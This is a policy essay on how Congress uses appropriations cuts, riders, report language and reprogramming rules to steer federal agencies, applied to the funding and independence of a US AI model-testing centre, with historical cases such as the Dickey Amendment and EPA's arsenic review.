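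AHCPR might well have faced a large cut in 1995 even if the panel had never written about back pain. Congress was looking for savings across the government, and it also closed OTA, which had no dispute with surgeons. AHCPR had also disappointed some of its early supporters, who had hoped that comparing treatments would painlessly cut the cost of health care.

However, general budget cutting does not explain well what AHCPR did next. The agency could have saved a fifth of its money by trimming its research teams and kept writing guidelines, but it ended the guideline programme, which had angered the surgeons. Most plausibly, the drive for savings put the agency in danger, and the surgeons' campaign largely determined what it gave up to survive. It is much less clear how much of the cut itself was due to the surgeons. A comparison with cuts to similar health agencies that issued no guidelines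 would help to answer that.

OTA faced no comparable lobbying campaign but fared worse than AHCPR. A research body can apparently lose its funding without making a powerful enemy if few outsiders would miss its work. Gray, Gusmano and Collins observed that Congress spends vast sums on basic biomedical research but is reluctant to pay for studies of how well health care works. Patients campaign for cures to their own diseases, but rarely for better comparisons of existing treatments.

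### Who would defend the American centre

The American centre has some of the same weaknesses. Its $10 million appropriation is less than a third of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation. An unfavourable test result could cost a developer a lot of money, especially if it delayed a new model shortly before the company went public. The centre has also lacked a permanent director for months, so nobody with a secure position can argue for its budget.

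Its organised supporters are mostly advocacy groups, universities and smaller companies. No leading American developer of frontier models signed the April letter to appropriators in its own name, although a trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association, signed it.

Unlike the back surgeons, at least one leading AI developer has asked Congress to strengthen the body that tests its products. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to ask for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*. OpenAI wanted the department to hire more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity and bioweapons. Altman also opposed any rule that would require companies to get government approval before releasing a model.

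These requests are consistent because a well-funded centre could give a company access to classified knowledge about weapons and find dangerous flaws before release, while also giving Congress an alternative to licensing. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* says the government would gain expertise but not a veto.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress establish the centre permanently, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computing. Once the centre had enough capacity, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for testing before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release, and the law would set a deadline for each test. If the centre missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

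That last provision would make the appropriation far more important than it is today, because appropriators could weaken the testing requirement without amending it. Suppose the centre had enough staff to test 12 models a year within the deadline, and developers submitted 12. If a budget cut then reduced its capacity to eight, up to four models could reach the public without a completed test. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws that regulate the same risks, so the states might be unable to fill the gap.

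A company's support may not last, either. AHCPR had little opposition until one of its panels published a finding that threatened surgeons' incomes. OpenAI has asked for a stronger centre, but the centre has not yet published a result that seriously damaged OpenAI's business. OpenAI's reaction to such a result would be better evidence of how far the centre can rely on its support.

The centre's work on national security should win it some supporters that OTA and AHCPR lacked. Members of Congress who distrust regulation may still want to know whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. But other agencies also compete for that work. The White House order of June 2026 put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating potential risks, while OpenAI preferred the civilian centre, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White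 House on AI safety* (2026). A member who wanted to close the centre could therefore repeat Packard's argument that another agency already does the job.

The centre could answer that argument most easily by pointing to published results, but it has stopped releasing them. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on 30 June to let it resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Until the centre does, most members of Congress will have little way to judge what they would lose by cutting its budget.

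## Riders: forbidding the use of money for a purpose

A rider lets Congress stop a single activity without changing the agency's total budget. Almost everything an agency does takes paid staff time, so forbidding it to spend money on an activity is often close to banning the activity.

Riders are common. Title V of the House's CJS bill for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8845, has 93 sections, and about 70 of them restrict how agencies may use money. These restrictions cover subjects ranging from firearms to oyster beds in the Chesapeake Bay.

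### The parts of a rider

A rider's opening words determine which money it covers. "None of the funds made available by this Act" covers only money from that year's bill. "This or any other Act" also covers money that Congress provides elsewhere, and the House Appropriations Committee used that wording against the rule on pistol braces. A section on digital material seized from members of Congress extends to money "from any other source".

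The American centre may have money left from earlier years, because funds in NIST's research account stay available until NIST spends them. Its loan from the Technology Modernization Fund came from outside the CJS bill. A rider limited to "this Act" would probably not restrict either.

A single verb in a rider's description of the forbidden act can matter. The pistol-brace rider forbids the government to "implement, administer, apply, enforce, carry out, or defend" the rule. If the rider omitted "defend", government lawyers could still argue for the rule in court. Other riders are much vaguer. One forbids enforcement of certain firearms regulations "to the extent that" they infringe the right to bear arms, so officials must work out which regulations do.

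A rider may also contain exceptions or conditions. Under the House bill, the federal firearms bureau could commit no more than 40 percent of its money unless it processed certain paper applications within 120 days and online ones within 60. This kind of rider is written as a prohibition but pushes an agency to act faster.

Some riders protect an agency from the executive. The same bill forbids using money appropriated by any act to transfer the firearms bureau's functions to another agency. A similar rider could stop the White House from moving the American centre's work elsewhere.

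Most riders expire with the fiscal year. Lawyers generally read a provision in an appropriations act as temporary unless Congress clearly makes it permanent, usually with a word such as "hereafter". The House bill has several permanent riders, including a ban on new user fees at the firearms bureau.

### Adding a rider and keeping it

House Rule XXI bars the regular appropriations bills from including provisions that change existing law. The rule is meant to leave lawmaking to committees such as House Science. But the House has long allowed "limitations", which only withhold money in the bill. A limitation cannot give officials new duties or require them to make judgments that existing law does not already require.

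A simple ban on publishing test results would therefore probably be in order. If the ban applied unless NIST's director certified that publication would harm no company, it would probably be out of order, because the certification would be a new duty.

The rule works only if a member objects, and the House can prevent objections. Its Rules Committee proposes the terms of debate for each bill, and these usually waive objections to what the appropriations committee has written, so language reaching "any other Act" can survive. Members who want to add a rider on the floor face more obstacles. The standing rules leave such amendments until last and let the majority leader move to end the process before members offer them. The terms of debate may also exclude an amendment entirely.

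Senate Rule XVI similarly bars amendments that add general legislation to an appropriations bill. It also bars limits that start or stop when a future event occurs, unless the law already authorises them. A senator can answer an objection by arguing that the amendment is relevant to legislative language already in the House bill, and the Senate then votes on whether it is. Negotiators can still drop or add a rider when they write the final bill, whatever each chamber adopted.

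Most riders last one year, so supporters have to renew them, but renewing a rider is easier than adopting it the first time. Committee staff usually begin with last year's text, so opponents need a majority to remove a rider. A continuing resolution normally carries the old conditions forward too.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) shows how hard it can be to remove a rider. On 13 May, Democrats tried to strike three from the 2027 bill and lost by 27 votes to 33, 27 to 30 and 27 to 33. Members could add a rider when it appealed to both parties. Adriano Espaillat, a New York Democrat, proposed one that would forbid law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying Americans' data from third parties. Four Republicans joined the Democrats, and the committee adopted it by 32 to 25.

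### A $3,500 violation

The main law that enforces riders is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend or commit more money than Congress has made available. A rider in effect sets the amount available for the forbidden purpose at zero, so even a small expense breaks the act. The agency must report a violation to the President and Congress. An official who commits one can lose their job, and a knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, though no one is known to have been convicted.

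The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gives opinions on whether an agency has broken a rider. The Justice Department gives its own opinions within the executive branch. In 2011 the two reached opposite conclusions about the same meetings.

That April, Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House CJS subcommittee, had put a ban on dealings with China into the year's spending act. The ban barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using the act's money "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" unless a later law specifically authorised the activity. Wolf objected to China's human rights abuses and wanted Congress to approve any cooperation beforehand, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China*.

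In May the science office's director, John Holdren, took part in two sets of talks with Chinese officials in Washington. SpaceNews reported that the office spent about $3,500 on the talks and a dinner.

The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011), dated 19 September, concluded that the rider was unconstitutional as applied to certain diplomatic work because Congress could not use an appropriation to take away the President's authority to conduct foreign relations. Three weeks later, GAO's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) found that the office had violated both the rider and the Antideficiency Act. GAO presumed that the rider, as an act of Congress, was constitutional and considered only whether the office had done what it forbade.

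GAO had no power to punish anyone. SpaceNews reported that Wolf asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account", but the department had already advised that such meetings were lawful. Holdren relied on that advice at a House hearing in November, and no court settled whether the meetings were lawful.

Congress could still respond by cutting the office's budget. In July the House committee had approved $3 million for the science office, down from $6.6 million, and Wolf's subcommittee complained of the office's "disregard" for the ban, according to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP*. The final act gave the office $4.5 million, about a third less than before, a cut far larger than any fines the violation could have brought.

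Wolf left Congress in January 2015, but his rider is still in the 2027 House bill. Congress has since added an exception for NASA and the science office. Either may deal with China if it consults the FBI and, 30 days beforehand, certifies to the committees that the activity risks no transfer of sensitive technology and that it will not knowingly deal with officials directly involved in human rights violations. The ban does not cover NIST, so the American centre, unlike the science office, could discuss testing methods with a Chinese counterpart without this certification.

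NASA has also read the ban more broadly than Wolf did. In 2013, organisers of a conference at a NASA research centre turned away Chinese scientists. Wolf wrote to NASA's administrator that his rider covered dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and did not bar individuals from attending a multinational conference. NASA reversed the decision.

### When a court decides

A court can settle what a rider means if the forbidden spending harms someone who can sue. Courts did this with the medical marijuana rider in the CJS bill, which bars the Justice Department from using its money to prevent states from carrying out their own medical marijuana laws. Marijuana remained illegal under federal law, and federal prosecutors kept bringing cases against growers and sellers in California and Washington.

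The government argued that the rider protected only the states, not people who supplied patients, according to Reason's *9th Circuit Says Feds May Not Prosecute State-Legal Medical Marijuana Suppliers*. In *United States v. McIntosh*, which decided ten appeals together, O'Scannlain (2016) rejected that reading for a unanimous panel, reasoning that a state cannot put its medical marijuana law into practice if federal prosecutors jail the people who follow it. The defendants could therefore ask a court to stop the spending, but they first had to show that they had fully complied with state law.

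That condition left trial courts much to decide. The Ninth Circuit (2020) described a later case in which it sent a man with a 162-month sentence back for a hearing on whether he had complied. In *United States v. Pisarski* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped spending on the prosecution of two men who had already pleaded guilty, after the trial court found that both had strictly complied with California's medical marijuana laws.

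The court in *McIntosh* also warned that the rider did not make marijuana legal. If Congress later restored the money, prosecutors could charge people for what they had done while the rider was in force, as long as the statute of limitations had not expired.

These defendants had an obvious injury because they faced prison. It is much harder to bring a case when an agency reads a rider too broadly and stops lawful work. A researcher who never receives a grant would struggle to prove that the rider was the reason. Officials therefore face a much greater risk of punishment for doing work a rider forbids than for stopping work it allows.

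### The Climate Service that Congress did not allow

The 2011 spending act also barred the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) from creating a Climate Service. NOAA had wanted to gather its climate research, data and forecasts into one office modelled on its National Weather Service. It described this as a reorganisation that would need little new money.

Ralph Hall, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, led the opposition. He argued that NOAA was going ahead before Congress had agreed, and that a service built around providing information could weaken the research moved into it. He later accused NOAA of setting up a "shadow" service despite the ban. NOAA's head, Jane Lubchenco, denied this. Congress refused the plan again for fiscal 2012, and NOAA gave it up.

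The rider applied to a Climate Service as NOAA had described it in a draft plan of December 2010. It did not forbid climate research or forecasting, and NOAA's existing laboratories and data centres continued both, but users did not get the single office that was supposed to coordinate the work. The rider was fairly easy to obey, because anyone could see whether NOAA had created the office. Its precise wording also made Hall's accusation hard to settle, since NOAA could lawfully do many of the things the new service would have done.

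### The Dickey Amendment

A one-sentence rider on gun research had much wider effects. In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, paid for research on gun injuries through its injury centre. In a 1993 study it supported, Arthur Kellermann and colleagues adjusted for other risks and found that people who kept a gun at home were 2.7 times as likely to be killed there as people who did not. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, campaigned to close the injury centre.

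Congress kept the centre open but made two changes through the act for fiscal 1997, which President Clinton signed in September 1996. Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored a rider under which none of the injury centre's money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also directed $2.6 million of the agency's money, the amount the CDC had spent on gun research the year before, to research on traumatic brain injury.

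Supporters of the rider argued that the CDC had been campaigning. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the injury centre, told the Washington Post in 1994 that attitudes to guns should change as attitudes to smoking had, and described smoking as now "dirty, deadly – and banned". Critics also found that CDC money had helped pay for a newsletter urging readers to organise pickets at gun manufacturers. They also faulted Kellermann's study because people who already feared violence might have been more likely to buy a gun.

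The newsletter is the best evidence for the supporters' case, since it used public money to tell readers to take political action. The objection to Kellermann's study is a normal scientific dispute, which better research could help resolve. In its report on the bill, the House committee accepted that the CDC might need to collect data on gun violence. So by the supporters' own account, research could continue as long as it was objective.

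The CDC's fairly narrow official guidance told grant recipients not to spend CDC money on political action or on trying to affect gun legislation. In practice, the agency's managers treated the amendment's phrase "advocate or promote" as a reason to avoid the subject of guns. The New York Times reported in 2011 that the agency asked researchers to warn it before they published anything about firearms, and then passed the warnings to the NRA as a courtesy. The law professor Allen Rostron analysed the amendment's text in *The Dickey Amendment on Federal Funding for Research on Gun Violence* (2018) and concluded that it did not forbid research on gun violence.

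CDC spending on gun injury research fell by 96 percent, to about $100,000 a year by 2012, according to Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a group that wanted stricter gun laws. In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (2017), David Stark and Nigam Shah used the number of deaths from each leading cause to predict how much federal research funding it would receive and how many papers would be published on it between 2004 and 2015. Gun violence received $22 million, 1.6 percent of the predicted $1.4 billion. Researchers published 1,738 papers on it, 4.5 percent of the number predicted.

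These gaps are large, but Stark and Shah could not show how much of them the rider caused. They did not compare them with the years before 1996, and falls received even less money relative to deaths. The CDC also lost its gun research money, through the transfer of $2.6 million, at the same time as it received the warning, so the first drop would have occurred even if its lawyers had read the rider narrowly. The rider better explains why the agency did not rebuild the programme from the rest of its budget over the next two decades.

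For fiscal 2012 Congress applied the same wording to the whole health department. Later events suggest that funding mattered more than clarifying what the rider allowed. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama told the CDC in January 2013 to study gun violence, and the White House said that such research was not advocacy. Congress did not provide the $10 million he requested, and the CDC did not restart a substantial programme. In March 2018 the explanatory statement with that year's spending act noted that the CDC had the authority to study the causes of gun violence, but Congress again provided no dedicated money.

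For fiscal 2020, Congress finally provided $25 million for gun research, half for the CDC and half for the National Institutes of Health, and new grants followed. The rider was still in force, with its wording unchanged. Dickey had changed his mind by 2012, when he and Rosenberg called for more gun research.

### No rider on AI evaluation

Congress has so far used appropriations to request AI work rather than forbid it. H.R. 8845 has no rider on AI evaluation in Title V or in its Commerce Department provisions, and none is known from the CJS acts for fiscal 2024 to 2026. For 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes only the minimum funding for NIST's AI work and the maximum for the centre. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* lists AI provisions in other 2026 spending bills, which mainly request reports, briefings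 and guidance.

The closest provision in the House bill is section 114, which forbids NIST to award grants or contracts for research that uses high-performance computers in China. The centre could still download a Chinese model and test it on American machines. The section might apply if the centre paid a contractor to test, over the internet, a model running in a Chinese data centre. NIST's own staff could probably run the same test, because the ban covers only awards to others. The section does not define "high performance computing", so NIST's lawyers would have to decide what counts.

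Section 573 could also cause doubt, because it forbids agencies to classify communications by Americans as misinformation or disinformation. A test of whether a model can write false news stories would probably be lawful, since the model's output is not obviously an American's communication. The centre would be more likely to violate the section if it built the test from real social media posts and labelled some of them as disinformation.

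The final act could still differ. A reader checking it should search both the general provisions for the Commerce Department and Title V, which contains riders for all agencies. Searching only for "artificial intelligence" would miss Section 114, which does not contain the phrase.

### A hypothetical rider in three wordings

The three riders below are invented. Each would apply to the American centre for one year.

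*"None of the funds made available by this Act may be used for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence."*

This would stop the centre from paying salaries, renting computers or signing contracts with that year's CJS money. Under section 508 of the House bill, the Commerce Department would cover any costs of dismissing staff from its other money. AI testing would remain lawful. Another NIST unit, the National Security Agency or the Department of Energy could do it, and the centre could still use money left from earlier years.

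The Commerce Department's lawyers would be the first to decide whether a replacement unit was the same centre under another name. The question could well arise, because the body has had three names since 2023. A member of Congress could ask GAO for an opinion, and GAO would probably look at the unit's staff and work as well as its title. Section 505 of the House bill would also require notice to the committees before NIST increased funds or staff for an activity to which Congress had denied money. Drafters who wanted to end the testing would need to add "or to carry out the functions of" the centre.

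*"None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to publish the results of any evaluation of an AI model developed by a United States company."*

The centre could still test American models and share the results with their developers and other agencies. It could probably brief Congress in private. It would have to stop publishing reports on American models, and many of its reports on Chinese ones. In 2025 the centre compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models. Under this rider, it would have to remove the American scores from that comparison, and readers would learn about a Chinese model's weaknesses without knowing whether American models shared them.

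It would be unclear whether the rider applied if the centre wanted to publish an average for all American models, wanted to test a Chinese model that an American company had modified, or received a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Lawyers for NIST and the Commerce Department would decide these cases at first. A company that learned of a planned report could ask a court to block it, as the marijuana defendants did with their prosecutions. It would have a better chance than most challengers because it could lose customers if the report were published, though a court would still have to accept that it had a right to sue.

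The House bill's ban on disclosing gun-tracing data shows how drafters could remove much of this doubt. It defines "disclose" to include summaries and analyses, exempts the data from freedom of information requests and lists the agencies that may still receive them. A publication ban written that way would be far less open to interpretation by the centre's lawyers.

*"None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to advocate or promote limits on the release of AI models."*

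This rider looks like the mildest of the three. The centre could test any model and publish the results. It could not campaign for a licensing law, but federal law already restricts lobbying with public money, so the rider would add little there. It would mainly affect statements that go beyond reporting a test result but stop short of campaigning. If the centre found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, it could surely report the finding. It is less clear whether it could tell the company to delay release until the safeguards worked, or publish a standard for when a model was too dangerous to release.

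A careful lawyer could defend both as technical advice about safety, but a cautious manager might forbid them and also remove the word "dangerous" from the report. The decision would rest almost entirely with the centre's managers. GAO can review an expense, but it would have little to examine if the centre had never written the sentence. No company would sue over a missing warning, and the public would not know that anyone had considered one.

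A member who only wanted to stop lobbying could avoid most of a rider's other effects by forbidding only the use of money "to support or oppose pending legislation on the release of AI models". The rider could add that it does not limit testing, the publication of methods and results, or advice to a developer about the risks of a particular model.

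## Report language, spending plans and the committee's consent

Congress has steered the American centre's testing through report language rather than riders. Unlike a rider, report language is usually not legally binding, but agencies follow most of it because the people who wrote it will also write next year's spending bill.

### A fighter for the Navy

The legal rule comes from a dispute over aircraft. In 1974 Congress gave the Navy money to begin developing a new carrier fighter. The Air Force was also choosing a fighter, and House and Senate negotiators wanted the two services to share a design. In their report on the fiscal 1975 defence spending act, they told the Navy to use the money to adapt the Air Force's choice for carriers. The Air Force chose the F-16, but the Navy preferred the plane that became the F-18, which was based on the losing design.

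LTV Aerospace, which had offered the Navy a carrier version of the F-16, protested to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. In *LTV Aerospace* (1975), he ruled for the Navy because the act provided a lump sum for Navy research and did not mention the F-16. He reasoned that when Congress provides a lump sum without restricting it in the statute, it does not intend a legally binding restriction, whatever the committees wrote in their reports. He warned that agencies ignored such instructions "at the peril of strained relations with the Congress".

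Four months later, GAO's *Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company* (1976) applied the rule to dollar amounts in committee reports. The reports had divided an appropriation for nuclear-powered frigates between two ships, as the Navy had requested in its budget. GAO found that the Navy could divide the money differently because the act did not specify the split.

Report language can still help explain unclear words in an act. GAO's *B-227033, B-227034* (1987), a decision about a military explosive, quotes *LTV*'s distinction between using a report to explain a statute and using it to add what the statute leaves out. If an act gave NIST money for "AI measurement", a lawyer could cite the committee's report to argue that measurement included testing for dangerous abilities. But if the act gave NIST money only for "necessary expenses", the report could not create a duty to run those tests.

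The Supreme Court unanimously adopted the same rule in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had run a programme in the Southwest that diagnosed and treated disabled Indian children. No statute mentioned the programme, but the agency paid for it from a lump sum and described it to Congress in budget hearings. In 1985 the agency ended the treatment, planning to move the staff to a nationwide effort, and families sued. The Court held that an agency decides how to divide a lump sum, and that judges cannot review the decision unless a statute limits it. Justice David Souter added that an agency that ignored Congress's expectations might face "grave political consequences".

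The American centre, which has no founding law either, is in much the same legal position as the children's programme. If NIST closed the centre and spent the money on other research, the centre's staff and the companies it works with probably couldn't get a court to restore it. The appropriations committees would be much better placed to object.

### When a table becomes law

Congress can make report language binding by referring to it in the act. This became important for earmarks in January 2008, when President George W. Bush ordered agencies to stop funding earmarks that appeared only in committee reports. The next month, GAO advised that a table or statement binds an agency if the text of the act incorporates it.

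Congress used this method for NIST's directed projects in fiscal 2026. The act, printed in the Congressional Record as *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), sets aside $405,331,366 of NIST's research account for projects "in the amounts, specified in the table" in the explanatory statement. NIST would therefore break the law if it gave a university half the amount listed for it and kept the rest.

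The "up to $10,000,000" for the centre appears in the same explanatory statement, but the act does not mention that amount. Section 4 of the act gives the statement as a whole only the effect of a statement by a House–Senate conference. The instruction to the Navy in *LTV* also came from a conference, and it did not bind the Navy.

So even if NIST's figure of $11.0 million for the centre in 2026 exceeded the ceiling, the excess would not have violated the Antideficiency Act. NIST also would not have broken the law by spending less than the $55 million minimum on AI. The negotiators could complain about either, but GAO would have no violation to report.

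Congress could have treated NIST's laboratories as it treated NOAA, whose money comes from the same bill. The 2026 act requires NOAA to spend $4.86 billion of its main account according to tables in the statement. The House Appropriations Committee's 2027 bill is looser and lets NOAA depart from the report's figures after following the notice procedure in section 505.

| Where Congress puts the amount | Example | If the agency spends it differently |
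|---|---|---|
| In the act | $175 million for the Hollings manufacturing partnership | It breaks the law |
| In a table that the act incorporates | NIST's directed projects | It breaks the law |
| In a report, with a notice rule in the act | NOAA's activities in the 2027 House bill | It may do so after giving notice |
| In the explanatory statement alone | The centre's "up to $10,000,000" | The figure does not bind, but section 505 may require notice of a change |

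Setting aside "not less than $10,000,000" for the centre in NIST's paragraph of the act would protect the money from NIST's managers as well as from the White House. But NIST would also find it harder to move the money if another laboratory turned out to be better at some of the testing.

### Directs, expects, urges, encourages

Agencies read the verbs in committee reports as a rough scale of obligation, although no statute defines them. "Directs" is an order, often with a deadline, and agency budget offices keep lists of these orders so that they don't miss any. "Expects" is usually a politer order. "Urges" and "encourages" leave the decision to the agency, although the committee may ask next year what it did. "Notes", "commends" and "is concerned" do not by themselves call for action.

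One passage of report language often combines praise, concern and instructions. In the statement accompanying a 2026 spending package, negotiators commended the Federal Communications Commission for effectively banning robocalls that use AI-generated voices, expressed concern that such calls were getting harder to detect, and directed the commission to brief Congress within 60 days, according to Mondaq (2026). Only the briefing required the commission to do any work. In the same package, negotiators directed the Treasury to report within 270 days on its use of AI against money laundering, but only encouraged the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study how AI affects jobs, which left the bureau free to do a small study or none.

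The surrounding words can matter as much as the verb. In the Senate's 2027 bill for the Treasury and related agencies, appropriators encouraged the General Services Administration to give a briefing on cloud security within 180 days, MeriTalk (2026) reported. A committee that sets a deadline for a briefing probably intends to get one, so the agency would be unwise to treat it as optional. In the explanatory statement, the same appropriators directed the Treasury to brief them on the risk that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at banks, but the bill itself would require the Treasury to send a cybersecurity spending plan within 30 days. If the bill passed, the Treasury would break the law by sending the plan late but not by giving the briefing late.

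Committees can also make demands about subjects far from an agency's main work. The House committee wrote in 2025 that it was "alarmed and concerned" by antisemitism on college campuses and directed the Commerce Department, among others, to report on it within 90 days, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations Bill Overview, Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025).

Each demand takes staff time. A report on AI testing that occupied two specialists for a month, at $250,000 a year each, would cost about $42,000. Ten such reports would take 20 months of specialists' time, or 8 percent of what a staff of 20 can do in a year. That would make little difference to a department with thousands of employees, but for the centre it could mean one fewer thorough evaluation.

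The committee can ask for a briefing, a report or publication, and its choice determines who learns the results. A briefing may leave no public record, and an agency need not publish a report it sends to a committee unless someone tells it to. The centre has stopped releasing its evaluations, so a member who wanted the public to see them would have to write "directs NIST to publish" rather than "directs NIST to brief the Committee", which would inform only a few dozen members and their staff.

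### Thirteen years for arsenic

Report language has delayed a scientific finding at least once. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses the dangers of chemicals through its Integrated Risk Information System, and other officials use the results to set pollution limits. In February 2010 EPA published a draft assessment of inorganic arsenic, which occurs naturally in some drinking water. EPA estimated in the draft that arsenic's potency as a cause of cancer was about 17 times the agency's existing figure.

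In July 2011 the House Appropriations Committee issued its report on the Interior bill, which funds EPA. Mike Simpson, an Idaho Republican, chaired the subcommittee that drafted it. The report told EPA to send its arsenic work to the National Academy of Sciences for review, and negotiators kept a similar instruction in the statement accompanying the final act that December. EPA complied, setting aside its 2010 draft and beginning a new assessment. In November 2013 the Academy published advice on how to conduct the new assessment. EPA finished it in January 2025, thirteen and a half years after the House report.

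The journalist David Heath, of the Center for Public Integrity, investigated the delay in 2014. He traced the instruction to Simpson and found that makers of an arsenic-based weed killer had employed a lobbyist who sought the review. EPA had planned to end most uses of the weed killer, but the companies could keep selling it while the science remained unsettled. Simpson explained the instruction by saying that a higher estimate of the risk might lead EPA to tighten the drinking water limit to a level small towns could not afford to meet.

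There was a reasonable scientific case for another review. In April 2011 an Academy panel examining EPA's work on formaldehyde had criticised how the agency chose and weighed studies, and said similar problems had appeared in other assessments. The arsenic estimate also relied heavily on data from Taiwanese villagers whose well water contained far more arsenic than most Americans' drinking water. To estimate the risk at lower doses, EPA had to assume how quickly risk falls with exposure, and that assumption strongly affects the result.

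However, EPA's own Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, had already reviewed the arsenic work twice. The extra review may have improved the evidence, but the final assessment still found arsenic to be a much more potent carcinogen than the old figure implied. The old figure stayed in use in the meantime.

The report language can't fairly be blamed for all thirteen years. The Academy gave its advice in a little over two, and EPA then took eleven more, under administrations of both parties. Without the House report, EPA might still have needed several years to answer its critics. But the instruction did make EPA start again when it already had a draft that outside experts had reviewed, even though no law required the Academy's review and there was no recorded vote on arsenic.

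A similar instruction could do more damage to an AI evaluator, even if the review were much faster. Arsenic's toxicity hasn't changed since 2010, so a late assessment is still useful, but developers often replace a frontier model within months. If a committee required six months of outside review before the centre released each evaluation, many of the findings would describe models that people had stopped using. The committee would do better to ask for outside review of the centre's methods once a year and let it release individual results quickly.

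### The spending plan

The act does not say how much the centre gets, so NIST's spending plan comes closest to setting the amount. Section 528 of the 2026 act requires the plan to be at least as detailed as the fiscal 2024 plan. If the 2024 plan listed NIST's laboratories separately, the Commerce Department cannot submit a single total for them. The requirement does not guarantee a separate line for the centre, which was new in 2024.

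The committees use the plan to check whether an agency has followed their report, and later to judge whether it has moved money. If NIST's plan gives the centre $8 million, a later increase to $10 million may count as a change even though the statement allowed "up to" $10 million. The plan can arrive late. In slides dated 27 March 2026, 18 days after the deadline, NIST listed its plan as still under review in the executive branch.

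Congress sometimes applies the rules for moving money to the spending plan itself. The 2026 act does this for the money NIST may spend on administering its directed construction projects, which is capped at 1 percent of $257.9 million, or about $2.6 million. NIST must send the committees a plan for that money and wait 30 days before spending it, a tighter legal control than Congress put on the centre's whole budget.

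### Section 505

Under section 505 of the CJS act, an agency may not use its money for any of eight kinds of reprogramming unless it notifies both appropriations committees 30 days beforehand. The section applies to the year's appropriation, to money left from earlier years and to fees, so NIST could not avoid it by using an old balance. The House committee kept the same eight kinds in its 2027 bill.

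| Change that requires notice | Possible example at the centre |
|---|---|
| Starting a programme, project or activity | A new team to test AI in robots |
| Ending one | Giving up tests for chemical weapons |
| Adding money or staff to work for which Congress denied or restricted funds | Reviving tests that a rider had stopped |
| Relocating an office or employees | Moving testers to the White House |
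| Reorganising or renaming an office or programme | Changing CAISI's name to CAISSI |
| Contracting out work that federal employees do | Hiring a company to run the cyberattack tests |
| Adding more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less, or cutting money or staff by 5 percent | Adding $600,000, or losing one post out of 20 |
| Using general savings in a way that changes an approved programme | Spending the pay for unfilled posts on computing |

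"Whichever is less" makes the rule strict for large programmes. NIST could add $500,000 to a $100 million programme without notice, but not $600,000, although that is only 0.6 percent. For cuts the section uses only the percentage, so NIST could cut $4.9 million from the same programme without notice.

Whether a cut requires notice therefore depends on what counts as a "program, project, or activity". If the centre counts as one, a cut of $500,000 from its $10 million requires notice. If only NIST's AI work as a whole counts, the base is $56 million, and managers could take $2.7 million from the centre without reaching the 5 percent threshold. The case for counting the centre separately is strong, because the negotiators named it in the statement and specified an amount for it. A committee could settle the question with one sentence in its report.

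The words "through a reprogramming of funds" leave another gap. NIST's lawyers could argue that renaming an office, or having its staff work in another building, requires no notice if no money moves between activities. The committees would probably answer that they listed renaming and relocation so that agencies would report them. The question matters in practice for the centre because of its new name and its officials' reported move to the White House.

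The duty to give notice is binding, unlike a figure in the statement. In 2014 GAO found that the Defense Department had violated the Antideficiency Act by spending about $988,000 to transfer five prisoners from Guantánamo Bay without giving the 30 days' notice that an appropriations act required. The department had plenty of funds, but it could not legally spend them on the transfer until it had given notice.

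Section 505 requires notification but does not mention approval. The requirement for the committees' prior approval appears only in the explanatory statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and that statement is not part of the law. The reason for separating the two requirements goes back to *INS v. Chadha*, a Supreme Court case about a student's visa.

### The committee veto after *Chadha*

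Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student, stayed in the United States after his visa expired. Immigration officials decided to let him remain, but a statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and in 1975 the House voted to have him deported. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the House could not do this alone. To change someone's legal rights, Congress must pass a measure in both chambers and present it to the President, who may veto it.

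Dozens of other laws had given one chamber, or even one committee, power to block an executive decision. A committee plainly could not have this power if a whole chamber could not, yet Congress kept writing requirements for committee approval into its bills. Louis Fisher, a specialist on the separation of powers at the Congressional Research Service, counted more than 400 new legislative vetoes in the two decades or so after *Chadha*, most of which required a committee's approval.

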